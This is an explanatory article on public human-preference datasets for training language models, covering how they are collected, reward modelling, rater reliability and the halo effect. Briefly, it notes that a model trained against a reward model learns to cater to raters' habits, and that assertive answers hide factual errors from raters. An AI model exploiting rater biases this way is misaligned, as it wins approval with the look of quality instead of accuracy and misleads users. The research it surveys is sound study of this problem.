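# What human preference ratings in public AI datasets measure, and why researchers simulate them

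## How are human preference ratings collected and what do the public datasets contain?

A preference dataset contains prompts (the questions and instructions people type to an AI system), answers to those prompts, and judgments of how good each answer is or which of several answers is best. Developers use this data to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce answers people rate highly. They also use it to rank finished models. Large companies keep most of the preference data they collect private. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta had disclosed little about the preference data behind its Llama 2 model beyond its size, over a million comparisons. Public research therefore relies on a modest number of open datasets, which differ considerably in who gave the judgments and what instructions those people had.

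### From a prompt to a trained model

One item from HelpSteer3, a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA released in 2025, shows how preference ratings are usually collected. The *HelpSteer 3* data card prints the item in full. The prompt asks for a JavaScript program that reverses the order of the words in a line of text, reverses the letters within each word, then inserts each word's first letter between every pair of letters. Two language models each wrote a program. The first program inserts letters, though arguably the wrong ones. The second skips the insertion step, so it outputs only the reversed text.

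Three raters then compared the two answers on a scale from -3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They gave -1, -3 and -2, and each explained their score in a sentence or so. The rater who gave -1 wrote that the first program "needs some improvements but is closer to the expected result". The rater who gave -3 thought it was a complete solution. NVIDIA averaged the three scores and recorded -2 as the overall preference.

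*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how this item was collected and filtered. The team took prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and drew each pair of answers from a pool of 17 models. Three to five annotators judged every pair, and those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering. Annotators could search the web but not consult a language model. The team then removed any pair that an annotator had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, it kept the three scores closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. The JavaScript item stayed in the dataset because its scores, from -1 to -3, were exactly two points apart.

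Developers then train a reward model on these judgments to give any answer a score. They usually build it from an existing language model. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues added one layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into numbers instead of more words. Training adjusts the whole network so that its scores match the raters' judgments as closely as possible. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

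The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) summarises the three-stage recipe that OpenAI researchers published in 2022. First, people write examples of good answers, and developers train a language model to imitate those answers. Developers then fit a reward model to human rankings of the language model's outputs. Finally, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic skipped the imitation stage and repeated the other two for about five weeks. Roughly every week, crowdworkers judged answers from the newest models, and the team retrained the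 reward model on those judgments.

In the final stage, the reward model, rather than people, scores each answer. Human preferences reach the language model only through these scores, so if the reward model has picked up a habit of the raters, the language model learns to cater to that habit too, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Scores and comparisons

The JavaScript item is a pairwise comparison that also records how strongly the rater preferred one answer. The other common format is the Likert rating, in which a rater scores a single answer on a short ordered scale. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, about 200 annotators scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their rubric, the written criteria a rater works from, defined each attribute and every level of the scale.

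Cost was one reason for scoring answers separately instead of comparing every pair. Four answers to a prompt need four ratings but make six pairs, and ten answers need ten ratings but make 45 pairs. HelpSteer2's annotators later rated two answers to the same prompt one after the other, because this made the scores better calibrated. A Likert rating can therefore reflect a good deal of comparison between answers.

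Developers fit a reward model to Likert ratings by regression. The model predicts a number, and training reduces the squared distance between the prediction and the human score. If an annotator gave an answer 3 and the model predicts 2.4, the error is 0.6 squared, or 0.36. If three annotators gave 2, 3 and 3, the prediction with the smallest total error is their mean, 2.67, which does not show that they disagreed.

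Comparisons need a different method, since a rater who prefers answer A to answer B has given neither of them a number. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of A winning depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

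Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. In training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater picked B, it is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards each other.

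The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. Two poor answers can have the same gap as two excellent ones, so a comparison alone doesn't show whether either was acceptable. A Likert rating does. Ratings can also be converted into comparisons by subtraction, but comparisons can't be converted into ratings. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) converted the HelpSteer2 ratings this way, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

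Researchers disagree about whether comparing answers or scoring them suits human raters better. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons for their public voting site because they saw no way to hold tens of thousands of visitors to one grading rubric. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, chose scores because they record how strongly a person prefers something. They concede that scoring takes more mental effort and that a 70 from one person may not mean the same as a 70 from another. Some recent evidence supports comparisons. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on pairs of models that never changed. Voters became more willing over time to call both answers bad, but in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner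 showed no trend.

Both methods of fitting reward models discard some of what raters expressed. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers how strong each preference was, then left out the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Wang and colleagues included HelpSteer3 pairs with an overall preference of zero in the public release but did not train their reward models on them. So reward models tend to learn from pairs on which raters had a clear preference.

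### Annotators and users

Annotators who follow guidelines usually judge answers to other people's questions. They have to infer what the asker wanted and then apply the dataset makers' written standard. HelpSteer3's standard included marking down answers in the wrong language and checking that code had enough comments.

On Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, users judge answers to their own prompts. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. They can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Users know what they wanted and may know whether an answer helped. But nobody tells them what should count as good, so a vote may reflect accuracy, tone, layout or amusement, and the record does not separate these.

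People in either role may be paid. Anthropic's paid crowdworkers for the HH-RLHF dataset ("helpful and harmless") wrote their own messages to the model and mostly used their own idea of what "helpful" meant, though Bai and colleagues told them that lying is not helpful. In a second part of the dataset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* of two answers, so the answer they rejected is the better one. PRISM's paid participants also judged answers to their own prompts. They had no guidelines on what makes an answer good and rated each one by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) combined the two arrangements in their Community Alignment dataset. Its annotators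 chose the best of four answers, sometimes to a preset prompt and sometimes to one of their own.

When people write their own prompts, each prompt is normally judged by only one person, so researchers can't compare that judgment with anyone else's. HH-RLHF and PRISM both have one rater per prompt. MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, has four annotators for every pair, HelpSteer2 has at least three for every answer, and Community Alignment has at least ten for 2,582 of its prompts. Much of what researchers know about disagreement between raters therefore comes from annotators, although the largest body of votes comes from users.

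Two well-known datasets use votes from the forum site Reddit and scores from an AI model instead of ratings from annotators or chatbot users. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) pairs Reddit replies and compares readers' votes on them. Early replies collect votes simply by being visible for longer. *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023) explains that SHP therefore includes pairs in which the later reply drew more support, because this suggests that readers preferred it. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, describes the result as a collective preference, in contrast to the individual choices in HH-RLHF. To build the UltraFeedback dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*UltraFeedback*, 2023) had OpenAI's model GPT-4, rather than people, score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This was an early large-scale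 use of AI feedback for training.

### The main public datasets

| Dataset and year | Who judged | The task | What the record holds | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | Paid crowdworkers | Pick the more helpful (or more harmful) of two answers in their own conversation | One choice, without ties | 169,352 comparisons | Bai and colleagues; size from Zhang and colleagues |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | Over 13,500 volunteers | Write, label and rank messages under shared guidelines | Five-point labels and rankings | 161,443 messages, 461,292 ratings | Kilcher and colleagues |
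| Stanford Human Preferences, by 2023 | Reddit readers | None: ordinary forum voting | Which of two human-written replies drew more support | 385,000 preferences | Hugging Face |
| HelpSteer, 2023 | About 200 US annotators | Score one answer with a rubric | Five scores from 0 to 4 | 37,120 answers | Wang and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, 2023 | GPT-4 | Score four answers together | Four scores from 1 to 5, with written critiques | 255,864 answers | Cui and colleagues |
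| LMArena votes, from 2023 | Visitors to the site | Compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt | A, B, tie or both bad | 1,799,991 votes in the August 2024 log | Chen and colleagues |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 paid participants | Rate answers to their own prompts, without guidelines | Hidden 1–100 score and a profile of the rater | 68,371 scored answers | Kirk and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | About 1,000 US annotators | Score two answers in turn with a rubric | Five scores from 0 to 4 | 21,362 answers | Wang and colleagues |
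| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | Three to five annotators per pair | Compare two answers | Preference from -3 to +3 | 9,125 pairs | Wang and colleagues |
| MultiPref, 2024 | 189 annotators, four per pair | Compare two answers | Slight or significant preference, or a tie | About 10,000 pairs | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Over 6,400 annotators, many of them specialists | Compare two answers and give a reason | Preference from -3 to +3, with reasons | 40,476 pairs | Wang and colleagues |
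| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Pick the best of four answers | One choice, with a written explanation in 44% of cases | 233,319 comparisons | Zhang and colleagues |

The dataset sizes are hard to compare because the units differ. Chiang and colleagues list HH-RLHF at 338,704 conversations, exactly twice the number of comparisons in the table, because each comparison contains two versions of a conversation. OpenAssistant has 66,497 conversation trees, but 52,159 of them contain only an opening prompt. The large LMArena log includes the time, the language and an identifier for each voter but omits the text of the prompts and answers, so researchers can see when voters changed their verdicts but not what they were reading. The HelpSteer2 figure excludes about half of all annotations, which NVIDIA and its contractor discarded, in some cases because annotators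 disagreed too much.

The answers also limit what a dataset can measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) splits a preference dataset into the choice of prompts, the choice of candidate answers and the labels that raters attach. If the candidates never differ in some respect, raters cannot express a preference about it. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from a language model in the usual way, on average only 15% of sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values, such as religious belief, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security first. Asking one model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these shares to 60% and 53%, and the team used this method to build Community Alignment.

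The models that wrote the answers also become outdated quickly. HelpSteer3 used 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and PRISM's answers are from 2023 and were limited to about 50 words. Both datasets therefore provide only indirect evidence of how people judge current models.

Researchers were still using these datasets in 2026, when Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, LMArena and Stanford Human Preferences, and Chen and colleagues reused the 2024 voting log. LMArena had passed three million votes by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the site, appeared in 2025. Newer projects apply LMArena's method to specialist work. *DSArena* (2026), for example, collects blind votes on complete data-science reports, along with the voters' reasons, so voters judge something closer to a finished piece of work than a single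 chat answer.

### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, whether by another rater or by the same rater on another day. Validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. If raters always preferred the longer answer, their ratings would be highly reliable but could be worthless as a measure of factual accuracy. Testing validity requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as a checked fact or whether a program runs.

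Reliability between raters is easier to quantify, but raw agreement misleads, because two people who scored at random would still match now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. For scores on an ordered scale researchers often use a version with quadratic weights. Wang and colleagues adopted it for HelpSteer2 on the ground that a disagreement between 0 and 4 is far worse than one between 0 and 1. The formula is

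$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which the first rater gave $i$ and the second gave $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share that chance would produce if each rater used the scores as often as before but without regard to the answers. Squaring makes a gap of four points count sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

Take two raters who score ten answers from 0 to 4:

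| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second rater | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The two raters match on six answers and differ by one point on the other four, so the average squared gap is 4/10, or 0.4. The chance level comes from pairing each of the first rater's ten scores with each of the second rater's ten, ignoring which answer they belong to. The average squared gap over those 100 pairs is 2.94. Kappa is therefore 1 - 0.4/2.94, or 0.86.

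If the second rater gives answer 9 a score of 4 instead of 2, the raters still match on six answers, and unweighted kappa, which treats every mismatch alike, stays at 0.49. Quadratic weighted kappa drops to 0.63 because the mismatch on answer 9 grows to three points.

Kappa also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. Suppose two raters each give a 4 to nine answers out of ten and a 3 to the other, but they pick different answers for the 3. They agree on eight of the ten answers, but their quadratic weighted kappa is -0.11, because raters who give almost every answer a 4 would agree about that often by chance. A low kappa can therefore come from answers that are nearly all equally good as well as from careless raters.

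## Do separate rubric scores measure separate qualities?

HelpSteer2's annotators gave every answer five scores: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These are five separate measurements only if raters can judge each property without the others interfering. In the published data, the helpfulness and correctness scores are almost the same, while verbosity is nearly unrelated to helpfulness. The wording of the rubric is one of several possible reasons for the overlap.

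### HelpSteer2's raters and rubric

NVIDIA recruited about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Wang and colleagues filtered out non-English prompts and prompts containing code because they did not expect the annotators to know other languages or how to program. Annotators skipped any remaining task that required real coding ability. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. The correctness scores therefore reflect what generalists could check about everyday requests. Annotators also recorded their confidence in each correctness score, with the lowest level meant for answers whose key facts they could not verify.

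The table summarises the ends of each scale and the resulting scores. The last two columns show the correlation with helpfulness, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Score | What earns a 4 | What earns a 0 | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Correlation, first HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Fully in the spirit of the request | Misses the essence of the request | 2.87 | 1.27 | – | – |
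| Correctness | Accurate and complete, with the task fully done | Entirely wrong, irrelevant, or the wrong task | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.943 | 0.853 |
| Coherence | Clear and consistent throughout | Incomprehensible | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.498 | 0.635 |
| Complexity | An expert's vocabulary | Language a child can follow | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.181 | 0.236 |
| Verbosity | Long or wordy for what the prompt asked | As concise as possible | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.060 | 0.256 |

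Helpfulness and correctness overlap by definition. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so it is meant to include everything else that matters. Correctness, whose full name is "Correctness/Completeness", covers more than factual accuracy. Raters lower the score for missing information or a partly completed task, and they give 0 to an answer unrelated to the prompt, even if every sentence in it is true.

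The guidelines include some rated examples, and the scores in these do vary separately. One prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness. The answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" also gets 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, presumably because the user wanted one word. Another prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. An answer that blames the disease on a tainted soul gets 0 for correctness, 1 for helpfulness and 3 for coherence.

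### How the scores correlate

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other can predict. In HelpSteer2, that share is 89% for helpfulness and correctness, and less than 1% for helpfulness and verbosity.

That raters could keep verbosity so separate from their overall opinion doesn't show that they could do the same for correctness. Being correct is always good, so a rater who likes an answer may give it a higher correctness score for that reason. Liking an answer gives the rater no reason to raise or lower its verbosity score, because a long answer may be thorough or tiresome.

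Coherence has a different problem, which is that most answers got the same score. The scores are whole numbers, so a mean of 3.64 is possible only if at least 64% of the answers got the top mark. This lack of variation limits how well coherence can separate answers, and it also holds down the score's correlation with anything else. In the first HelpSteer, coherence had a lower mean, a wider spread and a higher correlation with helpfulness. The later drop in correlation does not mean that users stopped caring whether an answer made sense.

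In the first HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues used regression to predict helpfulness from the other four scores, which together explained 73.0% of its variation. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so coherence, complexity and verbosity together added about 0.3 percentage points, though each made a statistically significant contribution.

Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became a stronger predictor of helpfulness in HelpSteer2 because newer models wrote almost uniformly coherent answers, leaving factual accuracy as the main difference between better and worse ones. But the first HelpSteer used one rater per answer, while HelpSteer2 averaged the ratings of three. Averaging removes some of the random noise that hides a correlation, so the correlation between correctness and helpfulness could have risen even if raters valued the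 same things as before.

Automatic scorers separate helpfulness and correctness even less. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026), a study of how to train a model for two goals at once, used model-based scores for both qualities on HelpSteer prompts. It reports a correlation of 0.981 between the scores, which favoured different answers in only 2.7% of pairs. Training for any mixture of the two qualities improved both. A developer willing to give up some helpfulness for more correctness would find few examples of that trade-off in this data.

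### A ceiling on the correlation

Measurement error limits how strongly two scores can correlate. Suppose helpfulness and correctness were really the same quality. Raters would still make slips, and if a slip on one score had nothing to do with slips on the other, the two recorded scores would drift apart a little. The standard formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_h \times R_c}$$

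where $R_h$ and $R_c$ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of each score's variation that is not error. The true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the observed one cannot exceed the square root.

HelpSteer2's kappa between pairs of raters is 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness. An average of three raters is more reliable than a single rater, and the Spearman-Brown formula estimates by how much:

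$$R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} = 0.92$$

If both averages have a reliability of 0.92 and their errors are unrelated, their correlation can't go above 0.92. The published correlation is 0.943. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the errors in the two scores are related.

The errors in the two scores could easily be related, because the same three people gave both. Suppose an answer deserves 3 on both scales, and two raters give it that. The third skims it, dislikes it and gives it 1 on both. Both averages fall to 2.33, so that rater's error makes the two scores look more alike.

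The gap between 0.943 and 0.92 is small, and the calculation rests on assumptions. It uses kappa as an approximate measure of reliability, which is reasonable for the quadratic weighted version when raters use the scale in similar ways. It also assumes the published correlation is between three-rater averages. NVIDIA filtered the data for agreement before calculating the final kappa, which probably makes raters look more reliable than they are. If so, the real ceiling is lower and the correlation exceeds it by more. Before the last filtering step, kappa was 0.706 for helpfulness and 0.715 for correctness, which gives a ceiling of about 0.88 by the same calculation.

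The first HelpSteer dataset allows a second check. Each answer had only one rater, so the ceiling is the reliability of one person's score, which can't be calculated without a second rating of the same answers. But even if these raters were as consistent as HelpSteer2's were after filtering, the ceiling would be 0.79, below the observed correlation of 0.853.

A wrong answer is usually unhelpful, particularly when the user asked for a fact, and finishing the task counts towards both scores under the rubric. The true correlation between correctness and helpfulness may therefore well be close to 1. That would explain a figure of about 0.9, but even a perfect true correlation can't raise the observed one above the ceiling, so the two scores must also share some error.

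Even careful, unprejudiced raters can make errors that affect both scores. A rater who misses a false claim will consistently score the answer too high on both scales. A strict rater will mark everything down. A third possible source of shared error is the halo effect, in which a general impression of an answer influences the scores for specific criteria. Psychologists have documented it in human ratings for a century. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces it to work by Thorndike in 1920 and cites it as a reason to judge criteria one at a time. HelpSteer2's correlations can't show how much each of these three contributes.

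### Experiments on the halo effect

To test whether a general impression changes a specific score, researchers have to change the impression without changing the quality being scored. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo did this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), using crowdworkers and answers from several language models of the time. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions.

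The team first drew up ten types of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- exceeding a chatbot's scope, for example by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring formatting or length requirements
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with information in the request
- self-contradiction

One group of crowdworkers marked which errors each of 900 answers contained. A separate group gave the same answers an overall rating from 1 to 5, by whatever standard they thought important. Because different people did the two jobs, one person's mood or strictness could not create a link between the error marks and the overall ratings.

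Hosking and colleagues then predicted the overall rating from the ten error marks using Lasso, a regression method that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six types of error kept some weight. Refusal lowered the rating most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. The other four types each occurred in under 1% of answers, so their zero weights do not show that people are indifferent to harmful content.

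The low weight for factual errors could mean that people care less about accuracy than about getting an answer at all, or that they don't notice when an answer is wrong. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, because crowdworkers judged which answers contained factual errors. If they missed many errors, many inaccurate answers would be marked "no factual error" and the weight would come out too low.

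The overall ratings also depended on what else the team asked. Crowdworkers who looked for errors also gave overall scores, which tracked nearly every type of error more closely than the scores from people who had never seen the list of error types. HelpSteer2's annotators also gave their overall and specific scores together, which may explain some of the agreement between those scores.

The clearest evidence of a halo came from mismatched answers that the team had included as an attention check. Each was a real model answer shown under the wrong prompt, for example a summary of one news story beneath a different story. Such an answer is irrelevant and inconsistent with the request, but the mismatch doesn't change whether its facts are true. The instructions were explicit that correct but off-topic information should still pass on factuality and contradiction.

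Crowdworkers rightly marked the mismatched answers down for relevance and inconsistency, and didn't mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, although moving an answer to another prompt can't make it contradict itself. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly judged the answer to be bad and then expected it to contain errors. A summary is also harder to check without its article, which could explain some of the factuality penalty but not the contradictions.

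In a further experiment, the team varied the tone of the answers by adding a hidden instruction that told the model to be cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions made the language simple or technical. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, this time in 1,500 answers, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers also carefully checked 300 answers to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

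| Tone requested | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The crowdworkers reported errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. Cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

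The researchers' own rates rest on roughly 60 answers per tone, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% reflects only a few answers. The crowdworkers' rates rest on about five times as many. Part of the gap between the two groups may also come from how the team combined ratings. It used the most common verdict on each answer, so an error that only one person spotted would disappear. But this would lower the crowdworkers' figures for every tone, so it doesn't explain why they missed so much more when the answer sounded confident.

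Technical language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. Overall ratings tended to be higher for answers with more assertive language (a correlation of 0.68) and more complex language (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that either could influence the other, since a good answer may sound more assertive.

For a dataset like HelpSteer2, the tone experiment matters as much as the mismatched prompts, because a specific score can be wrong for two reasons. The rater's overall impression can influence it, or the answer's style can hide what the rater is looking for. Separating the criteria better would not fix the second problem. HelpSteer2's annotators had training, a detailed rubric and human reviewers checking their work, so they may have caught more errors than these crowdworkers did, but their correctness scores still reflect only the errors they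 noticed.

### Comparisons of the same answers

Besides collecting the five scores, NVIDIA asked HelpSteer2's annotators which of the two answers they preferred. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released these comparisons a few months after the ratings. Annotators scored both answers first, then compared them on a scale from -3 to +3 with no zero. The team excluded ties so that annotators would look closely at small differences.

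The preferences followed the helpfulness scores closely. The correlation between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness was 0.90, and 93.4% of strong preferences accompanied a helpfulness gap of three or four points. This agreement is weaker evidence than confirmation by a second method would be, because the same people gave both judgments within minutes. A misreading would affect both, and someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the one with the 2.

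The comparisons did add detail. When two answers had equal helpfulness scores, raters still leaned consistently towards one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is coarse, so two answers that both score 3 may not be equally good.

Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and helpfulness scores favoured the second answer by about the same margin. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or people may favour whichever answer they read last. If reading order is the cause, the preferences and the scores contain the same error, so we can't detect it by checking whether they agree.

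Using all five HelpSteer2 scores instead of helpfulness alone changed results on RewardBench by about one percentage point or less in two comparisons. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on all five scores, which got 92.4%, and another on helpfulness alone, which got 93.0%. In the original HelpSteer2 work, a weighted sum of all five predicted scores did about one point better than predicted helpfulness alone, but the team had searched for the weights that did best on RewardBench.

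Those weights suggest that the verbosity score provides some information that the other scores don't. It was the only score with a negative weight, so the best-performing formula lowered an answer's total for wordiness.

### Psychometric studies of rubric scores

Researchers in educational testing have spent decades on similar problems with essay graders, and several recent studies apply their methods to AI evaluation. Their usual starting point is a many-facet Rasch model, which tries to separate the quality of an answer from the habits of the person scoring it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

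$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the answer, $\delta$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and $\rho$ is how severe the rater is. $\tau_k$ is the size of the step from one point on the scale to the next, which in this version differs from rater to rater. A higher $\rho$ lowers the odds of a high score on every criterion.

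Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Most raters gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence, much as HelpSteer2's raters did for coherence. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, and adjusting for this changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries. Two models trained on human feedback moved to the top, ahead of the model with the highest raw average.

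Differences in raters' severity would produce some correlation between criteria even if no rater's general impression affected their scores. The study's model gives each summary a single $\theta$, which assumes that all four criteria measure one quality and differ only in difficulty, so the study doesn't show whether they measure separate qualities.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to measure the halo, mainly in AI models grading student essays. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so correlated sub-scores don't prove a halo. Sunkavalli therefore used a Rasch model to predict each sub-score and compared the predictions with the actual scores. If the essays a judge scored higher than predicted on grammar also tended to score higher than predicted on argument, Sunkavalli treated this correlation as halo.

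An initial comparison across two different essay tests suggested that AI judges showed at least as much halo as trained human graders. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same test, the difference disappeared. A halo estimate from one rubric therefore may not apply to another, which is a reason for caution about any single figure for HelpSteer2. Asking the AI judge to score each criterion in a separate request cut the halo by half. The human equivalent would be to have different people score different criteria, which would cost several times as much.

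A rubric can also offer more levels than raters can tell apart. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had scored on ten aspects of hate speech, nine of them on five-level scales. The human scores fitted the Rasch model better after some of these levels were merged. Insult was reduced to four levels and humiliation to three, and several of the most serious items, including violence and genocide, became yes-or-no questions. AI raters agreed well with one another on violence even though they used its five levels out of order, so high agreement alone did not show that the scale worked.

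Overlapping criteria can still be useful for making a decision. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored AI systems' consulting work on five criteria and found that they probably reflected only two or three underlying factors, though it had not yet done a formal factor analysis. Scores for data integrity and correct execution had a correlation of 0.74. Each criterion still helped in deciding whether to accept a piece of work, because an attempt could do well on most criteria and fail on one. Averages and correlations give little weight to such cases. In HelpSteer2, they would be answers that are helpful but wrong, or correct but no use to the person who asked. There can't be many of them, because helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.943.

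## Which features of an answer do raters reward?

A choice between two answers shows which one the rater preferred but usually not why. To find out, researchers can pick a feature in advance, such as length, and test whether it predicts choices. They can also search the data for any difference that predicts choices, which may reveal preferences nobody thought to test for. Movva and colleagues searched seven datasets this way.

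### Finding features without choosing them in advance

The team first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, because its method is unlikely to detect whether an answer is right. The results therefore mostly describe how people judge advice, opinion, creative writing and conversation.

The team first ran both answers in a pair through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (1,536 here) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then subtracted one list from the other. The result captures how the answers differ, but a person can't interpret the individual numbers.

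A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then summarised each difference as 32 numbers, called features. It learned to reconstruct each difference as closely as possible using only about four features at a time, with the rest set to zero. Because two answers usually differ in only a few noticeable ways, this limit pushes each feature towards representing one recognisable difference, such as "uses emojis". A positive value means that the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative value means that the second does. Each dataset had its own autoencoder and its own 32 features.

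To name a feature, the team showed GPT-5 five pairs of answers with large values for that feature and asked what distinguished the answers in each pair. A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and judged which answer in each fitted the description better. If these judgments didn't correlate with the feature's values, the team dropped the feature. On average, the team kept about 20 of the 32 features.

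Only the last step uses the raters' choices. For each feature, the team fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value for the pair and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ holds length constant, so $\beta$ reflects the feature's link with winning at a given length difference. The team then converted $\beta$ into a change in win rate, which is how much more often A wins when A has the feature than when B has it. For refusals on LMArena, the change is -31 percentage points. Because the order of the answers is random, a refusing answer wins about 34.5% of the time and the other answer about 65.5%.

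These effects are correlations. Answers with emojis may win more often because raters like emojis, or because emojis tend to appear in answers that raters like for other reasons.

### How much the features explain

The team also trained an ordinary reward model on each dataset to estimate how well anything could predict the choices. It compared predictions using AUC, the chance that a pair in which answer A won gets a higher prediction for A than a pair in which answer B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, the named features averaged 0.672 and the reward models 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

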